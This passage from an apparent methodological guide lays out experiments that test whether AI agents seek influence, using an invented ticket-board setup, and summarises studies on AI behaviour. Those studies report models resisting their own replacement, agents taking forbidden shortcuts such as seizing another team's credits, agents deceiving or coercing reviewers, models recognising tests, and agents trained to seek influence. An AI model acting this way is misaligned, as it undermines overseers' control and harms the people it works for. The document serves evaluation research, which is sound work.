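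Another version of the experiment paid the models in coins for entering rooms. Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept going in and out of the best-paying room and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, although the coins had no stated use. Models may therefore pursue a currency just because it looks like a score.

These are older models, and newer ones probably handle coins better, but the ticket board can avoid the problem by using the task score as the currency. It should also show the agent its score after each action. The comprehension questions should cover the deduction for recruiting followers, for example by asking for the score of an agent that sorts 18 tickets correctly and loses 0.5 points for recruiting one follower.

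### The price ladder

A *price ladder* is a set of conditions in which the agent must give up increasing amounts of task payoff for the same influence. In this invented example, the agent can recruit one follower per run, at a price of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 point. The badge has the same four prices. Each run offers only one command at one price, so that the agent does not see the prices rising and guess the purpose of the test. The experimenter does 100 runs for each combination of command and price.

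| Price in points | Runs with a follower | Runs with a badge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 0.1 | 35% | 10% | 25 points |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 2 points |

In the free condition, recruiting and badge collecting differ by only 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −9 to 19, so that condition alone would have shown almost nothing. When each option lowers the score by a tenth of a point, most of the badge collecting disappears but more than half of the recruiting remains, and the interval for the difference is 14 to 36 percentage points. The drop in badge collecting also confirms that the score matters to the agent.

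The experimenter can summarize the whole ladder in one number by plotting uptake against the points the agent must give up and finding the area under the curve. Suppose that in each run there is a maximum number of points the agent would give up. Uptake at a given number of points is then the share of runs in which the maximum is at least that high, and the area is the average maximum. For example, an agent that would always give up as much as 0.5 points but never more would have 100% uptake from 0 to 0.5 and none after that, for an area of 0.5.

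With straight lines between the four prices, the area under each segment is its width multiplied by the average of the uptake at its two ends:

followers = 0.1 × (0.60 + 0.35)/2 + 0.4 × (0.35 + 0.10)/2 + 0.5 × (0.10 + 0.02)/2

= 0.0475 + 0.0900 + 0.0300 ≈ 0.168 points

badges = 0.1 × (0.55 + 0.10)/2 + 0.4 × (0.10 + 0.02)/2 + 0.5 × (0.02 + 0)/2

= 0.0325 + 0.0240 + 0.0050 ≈ 0.062 points

difference = 0.168 − 0.062 = 0.106 points

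On average, the agent would give up about 0.106 points more for a follower than for a badge. This is a difference between two valuations, like Bartling, Fehr and Herz's measure of the value of decision rights, so anything that raises both valuations equally cancels out. The average is small on a board worth 20 points, but in one run out of ten the agent gave up half a point. Running the ladder again on the expiry board would show how much of the 0.106 points depends on keeping the followers for later.

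With 100 runs per combination, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.065 to 0.147. This excludes any error from assuming that uptake changes in a straight line between the tested penalties. Recruiting falls from 35% to 10% somewhere between penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 points, and the follower area would be smaller if the drop came just above 0.1 and larger if it came just below 0.5. If we assume only that uptake never rises with the penalty, the difference could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.23. Testing penalties of 0.2 and 0.3 points would narrow this range much more than extra runs at the original four. The test should also include penalties above one point, the current maximum, because the agent still recruited in 2% of runs at that level.

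Another summary of the ladder is the loss in task performance at which uptake reaches 50%. This is about 0.04 points for followers and 0.01 for badges, so it ranks them in the same order. But it ignores the runs in which the agent gave up far more, which are the most worrying.

### Uneven curves in real models

Real models do not always respond to a trade-off this smoothly. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models choose 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many points. In one version, choosing 2 also gave the model free time. In five others, choosing 3 also led to something the model might want to avoid, such as deletion or human oversight. Mikaelson and colleagues kept the points fixed and varied the size of the added consequence from 0 to 10, with 50 runs at each level.

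The researchers found no trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations of model and version. In 22 combinations, including some of those 26, choices changed irregularly as the consequence grew. Free time had little effect, with no trade-off for five models and a weak one for the other three. This may be weak evidence of what the models would want in other circumstances, because the prompt gave them the goal of maximising points. The researchers also could not provide free time, whereas followers on the ticket board at least exist within the run.

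Irregular results can make the area under the uptake curve misleading. If the invented agent had recruited in 10% of runs when doing so lost it 0.1 points and in 35% when it lost 0.5, the area would still be positive, but it would not be the average maximum loss the agent would accept. The experimenter should first check that uptake falls as the loss increases, apart from small random variations.

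Mikaelson and colleagues also told the models that they were playing the final round, which removed any reason to protect future earnings. GPT-5's aversion to restrictions on its capabilities was no longer statistically significant in this version. But the estimated effect only shrank from 0.20 to 0.16, and there were 10 runs per level instead of 50, so the smaller sample may explain the loss of significance.

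### How far the prompt moves the price

Even a smooth curve can depend heavily on the prompt. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked models to choose between two hotel rooms on a user's behalf, in 240 different pairs. The rooms differed in price and in features such as the view and access to a club. From the choices, the researchers estimated how much each feature added to a room's appeal and how much each extra dollar took away:

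willingness to pay = appeal added by the feature / appeal lost per extra dollar

With no information about the user, Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay an estimated 849 Hong Kong dollars for club access. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, the estimate rose to 92,562 dollars, although no room in the study cost more than 3,200. The model probably would not pay that much. The estimate was so high because the formula divides by the effect of price on the model's choices, which had fallen close to zero. The same could happen on the ticket board if its score barely affected the agent's choices.

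Ignoring the price is sensible when somebody else is paying, but other changes are harder to justify. After three examples of the user choosing the more expensive room, the models valued club access 6.4 to 10.1 times as much, depending on the model. A longer description of the harbour view almost doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Leaving out the details of the club roughly halved its value, which is partly reasonable because those details included breakfast and evening cocktails. Rewording alone also shifted the results, though much less for Gemini than for Llama, whose estimates for some features became negative.

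The 0.106 points on the invented board therefore apply to only one prompt, and the experimenter should repeat the ladder with several wordings. Each wording needs its own badge curve, since a prompt that makes the agent careless about points will make it use both commands more often. The board should also start without posts from other agents about their new followers, because such posts could act like the examples of expensive hotel rooms and raise the number of points the agent will give up.

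### Trying harder after making a choice

Some experiments measure effort instead of a stated trade-off. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploratory experiment that gave models a Bitcoin wallet and asked them to send a small sum to a recipient. The payment tool always failed, so the researchers could count how many times a model tried before giving up. They did 50 runs for each recipient and excluded refusals. The models generally tried harder for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

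Opus 4.8 and Gemini made more attempts when they could choose the recipient than in any other condition. In 68% of these runs, Gemini had not given up when the researchers stopped it after 300 turns and about 149 attempts. Both models made fewer attempts when Betley and colleagues assigned them the same recipients. Liking the recipient therefore doesn't fully explain the extra effort, which suggests that these two models put some value on choosing. For GPT-5.5, the free-choice condition ranked only ninth out of 15 for persistence.

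This is not a test of whether models seek influence for its own sake. The user had asked for the payment, so every new attempt served the task, and the prompt attached no penalty to trying again. Choosing where a small donation goes also gives the model no control over other agents. A closer test would use a payment that works and a charity the user has already named, and let the model give up a tenth of a point to name a different one. The experimenter would need to check whether the model gave up the fraction of a point to make the choice itself or just preferred another charity.

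### Giving up a task to survive

Researchers have already put a task in conflict with something else an agent might want, its own survival. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed models in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents move around a grid to gather resources. The agents needed energy to stay alive, but their instructions did not tell them to survive. In one experiment, each agent had 20 steps to go north and collect treasure. The route was safe in the control condition. In the other condition, the agent had to cross a poison zone, and the prompt warned it that stepping on the poison would soon kill it.

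| Model | Went for the treasure, safe path | Went for the treasure, poison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

The design has two features worth copying. The agent is told about the poison's danger before it moves, and the safe path shows whether it can do the task at all. Without that control, GPT-4o-mini's 33.3% success rate would look like the same reluctance as GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o-mini often failed without poison too. The results are weak because the percentages appear to come from only six runs per condition. If the poison made no difference, a gap as large as six successes versus two would still arise about 6% of the time.

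It is also unclear whether the agents that turned back gave up anything. The models that always went ahead made only about half as much progress north through the poison as on the safe path, which suggests that they died before reaching the treasure. If so, an agent that cared only about the treasure would have had no reason to enter the poison either. An agent might also assume that whoever gave it the task would not want it to walk into poison.

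A better version would have the poison take effect only after the agent had delivered the treasure, so that the agent could complete the task even if the poison then killed it. It would also vary the risk of death, for example from 1% to 100%, to show how much danger each model accepts. The same design could test whether agents seek influence. A safe detour would lead to a potential follower, and each extra step would make the agent less likely to reach the treasure in time. The experimenter would need to state those odds and add an equally long detour to a badge for comparison.

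## Matched conditions in which influence helps the task

An agent that never recruits on the free or the costly board may have no interest in followers, or it may have overlooked or misunderstood the recruit command. If it recruits on the useful board, where each follower adds half a point, it has noticed the command, can use it and responds to what followers are worth, so its restraint on the other boards is evidence about its motives. If it doesn't recruit on the useful board either, that restraint is very weak evidence.

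### Varying usefulness and price together

A *factorial design* tests every combination of the features that the experimenter wants to vary. On the ticket board, these are what a follower adds to the score and what the agent gives up to recruit one. Suppose that a follower adds either nothing or 0.5 points, that recruiting deducts 0, 0.1 or 0.5 points, and that the agent can recruit one follower per run. Recruiting then changes the score as follows:

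| Deduction for recruiting | Follower adds nothing | Follower adds 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Only the two numbers should differ between the six prompts. The command stays in the same place in the tool list, and the agent has the same audience. When a follower adds 0 points, the prompt should say so, because leaving the sentence out would also change how much attention the prompt draws to followers. The experiment uses the same six combinations for badges. With 100 runs for each combination and command, it takes 1,200 runs.

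Two of the combinations leave the score unchanged. In the first, recruiting a follower neither adds nor deducts points, and in the second, the follower adds 0.5 points and recruiting deducts 0.5. An agent that only counts points should recruit about equally often in both. If it recruits much more often in the second, the mention of a bonus probably attracts it more than the points do.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used this approach across 628,653 runs. They varied 12 features of 11 scenarios, such as whether the AI faced replacement and what the date was, and recorded how often 23 models did something that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message. They set each feature at random and independently of the others, which let them estimate each feature's effect separately.

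One of the features, whether the bad action would achieve its purpose, had little effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the models' behaviour. But they did not measure whether the models had understood the difference, which was often subtle. The ticket prompt avoids some of this problem by stating a follower's value as a number.

Even a clear bonus for followers could increase recruiting only because it draws attention to the recruit command. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, gives the similar example of a model that deletes more messages when its goals conflict with people's. The conflict may give the model a motive, or it may only make the opportunity to delete messages more noticeable. Giving badges the same bonus shows how much a bonus raises uptake of any command.

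Revising the board can also bias the comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no bad behaviour in their first scenarios, so they changed the scenarios until it appeared. If the ticket experimenter did this only with the free board, rewriting its prompt until the agent recruited, the new wording might suit that version in particular, and some of the increase in recruiting would be luck. The experiment would then overstate how tempting the free board is compared with the useful one. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by trying their changes on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. The ticket experimenter should do the same, and then collect fresh runs for the final comparison.

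### Results from one setting may not carry over

Factorial experiments on manipulation come closer to social influence. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in six settings, including a sales conversation and a hiring-style committee. The 13,590 scenarios varied whether the instructions allowed manipulation, what incentives the model had and how useful manipulation was.

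In one setting, two copies of a model divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claimed to value them, so exaggerating brought a larger share. The penalty for exaggerating was 0, 80 or 250. At 80, a model that exaggerated could at best break even, and at 250 it always lost more than it gained. Five of the models exaggerated less as the penalty rose, but Llama hardly responded. An agent that ignores penalties could look strongly attached to followers on the costly ticket board. Such an agent should ignore bonuses too, so the useful board, like the badges, helps to identify it.

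The usefulness of manipulation had the largest effect in the debate, sales and committee settings, but mattered less than incentives or instructions in the other three. The models' rankings also changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of only 0.055 across the first five (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. A single ticket board is therefore a poor basis for ranking models by their interest in influence, and an experimenter who wants a ranking should repeat the test with quite different tasks.

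### Measuring the response to incentives

The simplest measure of how an agent responds to incentives is the change in uptake when followers become useful:

response to incentives = uptake when useful − uptake when useless

If the agent recruits in 40% of runs on the free board and 85% on the useful board, its response is 45 percentage points. The agent can recruit both for the followers themselves and for the points in the same run, so the 85% can't be divided into 40% of runs with the first reason and 45% with the second, even if curiosity and habit played no part.

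Suppose that the appeal of followers is enough to make the agent recruit in 60% of runs, and the appeal of points is enough in 80%, independently of each other. On the useful board, the agent fails to recruit only when both are too weak, so uptake is

1 − 0.40 × 0.20 = 92%

Subtracting the 60% leaves 32 percentage points, although points alone would have been enough in 80% of runs. The experimenter could divide the 32 by the 40% of runs in which followers alone were not enough, which gives the correct 80%. But this works only if the two motives are independent. If points appealed to the agent in every run in which followers did, uptake on the useful board would be 80%, and the same calculation would give 50% instead of 80%.

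Subtraction is especially misleading when uptake is close to 0 or 100%. The odds of recruiting are the chance that the agent recruits divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a bonus always multiplies these odds by 4.5:

| Uptake without the bonus | Uptake with the bonus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points |
| 95% | 99% | 4 points |

The bonus multiplies the odds by the same factor each time, but the difference in uptake is about ten times as large in the middle of the range. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore prefer to compare odds. They point out that a rise from 1% to 5% is much more significant than one from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points. The first multiplies the odds by about 5.2 and the second by about 1.2.

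Odds do not separate the motives either, and they become unusable when an agent recruits in none of its runs or all of them. It is better to choose bonuses and deductions that keep the recruitment rate away from 0% and 100%. If the agent always recruits on the useful board, the experimenter can raise the deduction until the agent sometimes declines, and then compare useful and useless followers at that deduction.

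### Useful and useless shortcuts

The benchmark *Instrumental Choices* includes a comparison much like the one between the useful and free boards. Its seven tasks run in a computer terminal, and each has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of money for cloud services. The agent can scale down the team's services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts include overriding maintenance controls and leaving hidden notes for future sessions.

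The researchers made eight variants of each task, and ten models attempted every variant three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the computer to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut and, separately, whether it had completed the task. The table gives the results for five of the variants.

| Variant | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Policy forbids a useful shortcut (baseline) | 4 (1.9%) |
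| Same, but the policy is vague | 14 (6.7%) |
| Policy permits a useful shortcut | 17 (8.1%) |
| Policy permits a useless shortcut | 1 (0.5%) |
| Policy forbids a useful shortcut, and the official procedure cannot succeed | 37 (17.6%) |

In the other three variants, somebody was watching the agent or success was critical, and each had three to six cases. In total there were 86 cases, or 5.1% of runs, including the 18 in which the policy permitted the shortcut. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

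The two variants with permission differ in whether the shortcut helps with the task. Making it useless reduced the number of cases in which agents took it from 17 to 1 (7.6 percentage points), so the agents mostly took permitted shortcuts because they were useful. *SysAdmin* has no such comparison.

Keeping permission the same in both variants was a good choice. In the baseline, where the policy forbade the shortcut, only four runs included it even though it was useful. A version with a useless forbidden shortcut could not have had many fewer, so the effect of usefulness would have been very hard to detect. The ticket board should therefore not forbid recruiting, because a rule against it could hide both kinds of interest in followers.

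Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect in percentage points, raising shortcut use by 15.7 points over the baseline, about twice the effect of making the shortcut useful. Usefulness had the larger effect on the odds, which rose about 18-fold, compared with 11-fold for blocking. Both rankings are uncertain. The useless variant had only one case of shortcut use, so the 95% interval for the 18-fold increase runs from about 2.4 to 140, even if we treat all the runs as independent. The blocked variant also tests whether the agent can get around the block, so its 17.6% rate of shortcut use depends partly on ability.

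Confusion about the jobs explains little, because the agents completed 98.9% of the runs in which the official procedure was available. The researchers also had three AI models review the 86 cases. In 83 of them, the records supported the interpretation that the agent took a shortcut to do the task, and in 74 of these the agent had tried the official procedure first. In two others, the detector had apparently mistaken commands that only read files for attempts to change them. An experimenter who counts recruit commands automatically should also read some of the transcripts to check for such errors.

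A smaller follow-up repeated three of the blocked tasks with the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the researchers gave them an accepted way to report that they were stuck, this fell to 4 of 18. A reminder to report problems instead of breaking policy had the same effect. Many of the original shortcuts may therefore have come from the models' tendency to avoid leaving a job unfinished. This tendency is less likely to affect the ticket agent, which can sort every ticket without recruiting anyone.

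Credits and maintenance controls can give an agent resources or more time, but none of these shortcuts gives it social influence, because the benchmark has no other agents to lead or persuade. The single case in the useless variant suggests that these models rarely take credits or controls they have no use for, and the upper end of the 95% interval is just under 3%. An agent that ignores spare credits could still be eager to collect followers.

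### One decision, two roles

Matched conditions can also vary who gets the influence. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to study self-preservation. In its scenario, a company was deciding whether to replace its AI system with a new one that had slightly better test scores. Each model advised the company twice, once as the current system and once as the possible replacement. The two systems' scores were the same both times, so the model should have given the same advice.

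The main measure is how often a model advised keeping the current system when the model was that system, but advised replacing it when the model was the replacement. Across 1,000 scenarios, this rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and it was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. A model that flipped a coin each time would score 25%.

A low rate does not necessarily mean that a model is consistent. A full breakdown of the answers, in which the rates differ slightly from the main results, shows why:

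| Advice as current system | Advice as replacement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Replace | 3.7% | 77.0% |
| Replace | Keep | 23.7% | 0.0% |
| Replace | Replace | 66.3% | 22.8% |
| Keep | Keep | 6.3% | 0.2% |

Claude changed its advice depending on its role in 27.4% of scenarios, but the change usually went against its own side. In another test, which used real models' published scores, it accepted replacement by almost any challenger, including some with worse results. It may have been deferring to challengers without properly weighing the evidence.

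Models favoured themselves most when the replacement was only slightly better, especially when the average gap was under two percentage points. As the current system, they often mentioned risks or switching costs that were not in the prompt, but they dismissed those costs when they were the replacement. A small improvement may not justify a change, so Migliarini and colleagues also asked several models for advice as a neutral outside evaluator. In that role, the models often preferred to keep the old system when the gap was small, but favoured the replacement as the gap grew. In the models with the highest rates, advice given as the replacement mostly agreed with the neutral advice, while advice given as the current system did not, so the reversals came mainly from resisting replacement.

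### Choosing a moderator

The same method can test whether an agent wants influence for itself. Suppose the invented board needs a moderator, who will choose the discussion topics but cannot affect anyone's score. The two candidates, Agent 1 and Agent 2, have identical records. The agent under test chooses between them, and it is Agent 1 in half of its runs and Agent 2 in the other half.

Because the candidates are equal, neither choice is wrong, and an agent with no preference may pick at random. A suitable measure is

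self-preference = share choosing itself as Agent 1 + share choosing itself as Agent 2 − 1

Self-preference is 1 for an agent that always chooses itself and −1 for one that always chooses the other agent. It is zero for an agent that picks at random. It is also zero for an agent that always picks Agent 1, since that agent chooses itself every time when it is Agent 1 and never when it is Agent 2. An agent that chooses itself in 80% of runs as Agent 1 and 55% as Agent 2 has a self-preference of 0.35.

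The experimenter can then make the post useful by adding two points to the moderator's own score. An agent that takes the post only in this version probably wants the points. As a decoy, the board could offer the title of "greeter", which brings no powers. An agent that gives itself the two posts equally often may like titles or tend to put itself forward.

Candidate names that reveal the underlying models could affect how an agent votes. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, had four models answer science questions and vote on the answers. GPT-5 voted for its own answer 88.4% of the time when the voters could see which model had written each one, up from 81.0% when they couldn't. An agent on the ticket board has to know which candidate it is, but not which model either candidate runs on.

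Group labels can also affect the choice. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 9 to 25 agents to elect a leader, with nothing at stake except reaching agreement. When agents could see labels naming each other's model family, they split into factions along those labels, even when the labels were false. Colours had a similar effect, and no such factions formed without labels. If the moderator candidates had labels, an agent might support a member of its own group without caring who had the power. The study mainly measured who agreed with whom, so it does not show how much the agents wanted to lead.

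Role-playing could produce a high self-preference without any desire for influence. Some of Migliarini and colleagues' prompts told the model, "You must speak as the system described." A model may read that as a request to argue for the system, as a lawyer argues for a client. Such a model would still concede when the replacement was much better, as many models did. Comparison with the neutral evaluator cannot rule out this explanation, because it shows that the role changed the advice but doesn't show why.

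*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) uses a 2×2 design to separate the effect of a role from the effect of payoffs. Agents either receive a description of a character and its motives or do not, and they either see the full payoff table or have to infer the payoffs from a story. If an agent acts in character even when it can see that another action has a higher payoff, the role is probably driving its choice. The moderator test could use a similar design, with or without a description of Agent 1 as ambitious and with or without the two extra points.

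Another check is to let the model choose the moderator while it works as an assistant to one of the candidates. If it favours that candidate as strongly as it favours itself in the main test, loyalty to whichever side it is on would explain both results. A much stronger preference for itself would be harder to explain by loyalty.

### Valuing a situation for what it leads to

The half-point bonus makes followers useful immediately, but an agent might also value them for what they could lead to later. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models value situations for what they could lead to. They repeatedly asked models which of two described situations they would prefer, and used the answers to estimate a utility, or numerical value, for each situation.

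They then wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two final ones. One starting situation might have a 70% chance of leading to the good ending, and the other only 20%. If a starting situation matters only as a means, its utility should be

U(start) = P(good ending) × R(good) + P(bad ending) × R(bad)

where P is the chance of each ending and R is its value. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, the starting situations should be worth 7 and 2. Mazeika and colleagues looked for the values of R that best fitted each model's utilities and measured the remaining error. The error was smaller in larger models, which suggests that they valued the starting situations at least partly for what followed. When the researchers replaced the realistic chances with unrealistic ones, the fit was poor even in larger models. So the good fit was not just due to a formula flexible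 enough to match any set of answers.

An experimenter could use the same equation to look for value that later benefits do not explain. Suppose that on another invented board, 50 followers raise the chance of winning a useful vote from 20% to 70%, and that winning is worth 10 and losing 0. The followers should add 5 to the value of the starting situation as a means to winning. If the model's choices imply that they add 8, the other 3 may reflect a liking for followers themselves, or another benefit the experimenter left out. On the free board, followers lead to nothing of value, so they should add nothing.

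For power, Mazeika and colleagues used a different analysis. They scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and compared those scores with the models' utilities. The models tended to favour outcomes that gave them power without coercion, and this tendency did not change with scale. Larger models were more averse to coercive power. The analysis does not subtract the value of what power could lead to, so it cannot show whether the models value power for itself or for its uses.

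These utilities also come from stated preferences, which can be a poor guide to action. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest estimated utility just over 60% of the time. Even then, they only had to name a painting, with no effort needed to save it. If a model's answers imply that it values useless followers, the costly board can test whether it will give up points for them.

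## Checking that the test could detect the motive

If the invented ticket agent never recruits a follower in 300 runs of the free board, it may have no interest in influence, but it may also have overlooked the recruit command, lacked the skill to win followers, or realised that it was in an experiment. Each of these other explanations needs its own check. An experimenter can also train an agent to want influence and see whether the test detects that motive.

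### Noticing the offer and being able to take it

The agent's written reasoning on the free board can also show whether it noticed the command. If the agent considers recruiting and decides against it, it clearly noticed the command. If it never mentions recruiting, the experimenter can ask it in separate runs which commands would help an agent win a vote. A wrong answer suggests that the agent did not understand what it was turning down.

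As long as the recruit command always works, the test doesn't depend on the agent's ability to persuade. On a more realistic board, where the agent has to talk others into following it, an agent that wants followers might try and fail. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models can influence one another. In three of its five settings, an agent sought a reviewer's approval for something the reviewer had good reason to reject, such as code with a security flaw. In the other two, it negotiated a meeting time or tried to steer a fellow researcher towards an unproductive project. Smith and colleagues told the agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without this instruction.

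Across the three review settings, telling the agent to deceive raised approvals by 31 percentage points, telling it to persuade raised them by 19, and telling it to coerce raised them by 6. Part of each increase may be because only the instructed agents could keep trying after a rejection. In the research setting, where the agents used only persuasion, the other researcher changed direction 21 percentage points more often.

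The agents were following instructions, so these results show an ability to influence other agents, not a motive to do so. The same method can be used to check the ticket board test. The experimenter tells the agent to gain as many followers as it can. If it still gains none, then gaining none in the main test is little evidence about its motives. Refusals complicate this check because they may reflect unwillingness rather than inability. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused in 95% of its coercion runs in the review settings. Success also varied greatly with the setting and the model being influenced, so the check should use the same board and the same potential followers as the main test. Counting attempts to recruit also helps, because a failed attempt is still evidence of the motive.

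### Guessing the purpose of the test

An agent that works out what the experimenter is looking for may avoid recruiting in order to make a good impression, or recruit in order to play along. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a review of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, tested whether six recent models could infer what each simulation was about and what result to expect from its instructions. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. In a pilot review of 39 papers, older models were right in 50.8%.

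The rate varied widely by subject. Models identified about 95% of the experiments on bargaining and dividing money, which often copy famous games, but only 25% of the open-ended agent societies. They identified about 60% of the studies of network formation and influence, the category closest to the ticket board. These rates are for models that were asked to identify the experiment, and an agent busy sorting tickets may never think about the question.

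Agents can behave differently when they recognize what an experiment is testing. One experiment that the review repeated tested an old theory that people tend to befriend their enemies' enemies. When the prompt listed who was friends with whom, 60.7% of the groups of three ended up in a pattern that fits the theory, and agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. When the agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, this fell to 34.4%. The redesigned experiment also gave the agents distinct personalities, so hiding the purpose may explain only part of the drop.

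The review's method of asking models to guess a study's purpose works just as well for the ticket board, although its principles are meant for studies that use AI agents to learn about people and it exempts studies of how the agents themselves behave. The experimenter can show the model the prompt in separate runs and ask what the test is for. If it often answers "whether I seek influence", the prompt needs rewriting. It is also worth comparing how often the agent recruits followers when the wording makes the purpose easy to guess and when it does not. If the agent recruits only when the purpose is harder to guess, its restraint in the other case is poor evidence that it does not want followers.

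A more ambitious solution is to teach the model the revealing facts through training and keep them out of the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models do what they believe their grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. When the prompt described such a conflict, models could recognise it as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the conflict as a test and then submitted the code that users would prefer. The researchers therefore trained models on thousands of invented articles and memos about what the grader rewards, so that the models would hold the belief before reading the prompt. An experimenter could similarly teach a model that followers have no effect on scores. This takes much more work than writing a sentence in the prompt, and the model may not recall the fact at the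 right moment, as happened in some of the paper's tasks.

### Training an agent to want influence

None of these checks shows that the test would detect the motive in an agent that had it. To show that, the experimenter needs a *positive control*, an agent known to have the motive. One way to create one is to start with three copies of a small open model. The influence-trained copy earns reward for gaining influence in every training episode, whether or not influence helps with the task. The score-trained copy earns reward only for its task score, on tasks where influence helps. The third copy gets no further training.

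A reward for influence has existed since Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used one to train small game-playing networks. Their agents received

reward = *α* × task reward + *β* × influence

where *α* and *β* set the weight of each part. To measure influence, Jaques and colleagues compared what another agent was likely to do after the influencer's actual action with what it would do on average across the actions the influencer could have taken. The influence is the gap between these two sets of probabilities, which they measured with a standard formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over all the other agents.

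On the invented board, suppose a follower votes for passwords as the next topic with a probability of 90% after the agent proposes it, but only 50% on average across everything the agent might have proposed. The agent's influence on that vote is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If the proposal had made no difference, the influence would be zero. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that this reward does not depend on whether the influence benefits anyone, and the influence-trained copy needs a reward with that property.

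Jaques and colleagues used an influence reward to help agents cooperate, and it did. In one of their games, where agents shared a limited supply of apples, the agents did best when the part of the network that sent messages learned from this reward alone. The listeners could ignore messages that did not help them find apples, so a sender could gain influence only by being useful. An agent that seeks influence may therefore just look helpful wherever influence helps with the task.

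The three copies should differ on the ticket boards as follows:

| Copy | Free board | Costly board | Useful board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-trained | Recruits often | Recruits often unless the deduction is large | Recruits often |
| Score-trained | Recruits about as often as it collects badges | Almost never recruits | Recruits often |
| Untrained | Shows the model's original rate | Shows the model's original rate | Recruits if it notices and understands the bonus |

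The useful board cannot distinguish the two trained copies, so the free and costly boards must. Suppose the influence-trained copy recruits in 80% of runs on the free board and the score-trained copy in 75%, with similar figures on the costly board. A new agent that recruits in 78% of runs could have either motive. The test would then be unfit for use, even if the experimenter had matched its conditions carefully.

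If every training task rewards the score-trained copy for recruiting, the copy may learn to recruit everywhere, which is the habit Turner predicts. Flagging it would then be correct. To avoid this, the copy's training should include some tasks where recruiting lowers the score and the prompt includes that fact.

The influence-trained copy could also learn just to repeat the recruit command if it trains with that command before the test. It is better to train it on other kinds of influence, such as winning votes or taking charge of another agent's queue, and save the recruit command for the test.

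### A test that failed its first check

Before measuring whom ordinary models were trying to please, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model to act for that party and kept the runs in which it did. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own aim, and trained it on the results. The same method could produce an influence-seeking agent without a special reward.

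The researchers' first test did not distinguish the three versions. They used documents to teach each model that one party preferred a certain coding style, then measured how far the model moved towards that style. All three moved by about the same amount, whichever party it was. For instance, the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that it believed EU law required, because it concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law. Without the trained versions, the researchers might have mistaken this for a real interest in EU law.

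The second test set two parties against each other, with one preferring the style and the other its opposite. On short programming tasks, every model now sided with the party it had learned to please. On three other kinds of coding task, the test still worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the user version leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this mostly to the user version itself, which had learned its aim least well and came from a model that already favoured the grader. It had still moved towards the user compared with the original model. The untrained copy matters on the ticket board too, because a trained copy may have started with a strong tendency in the other direction.

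### Making sure the control is a good one

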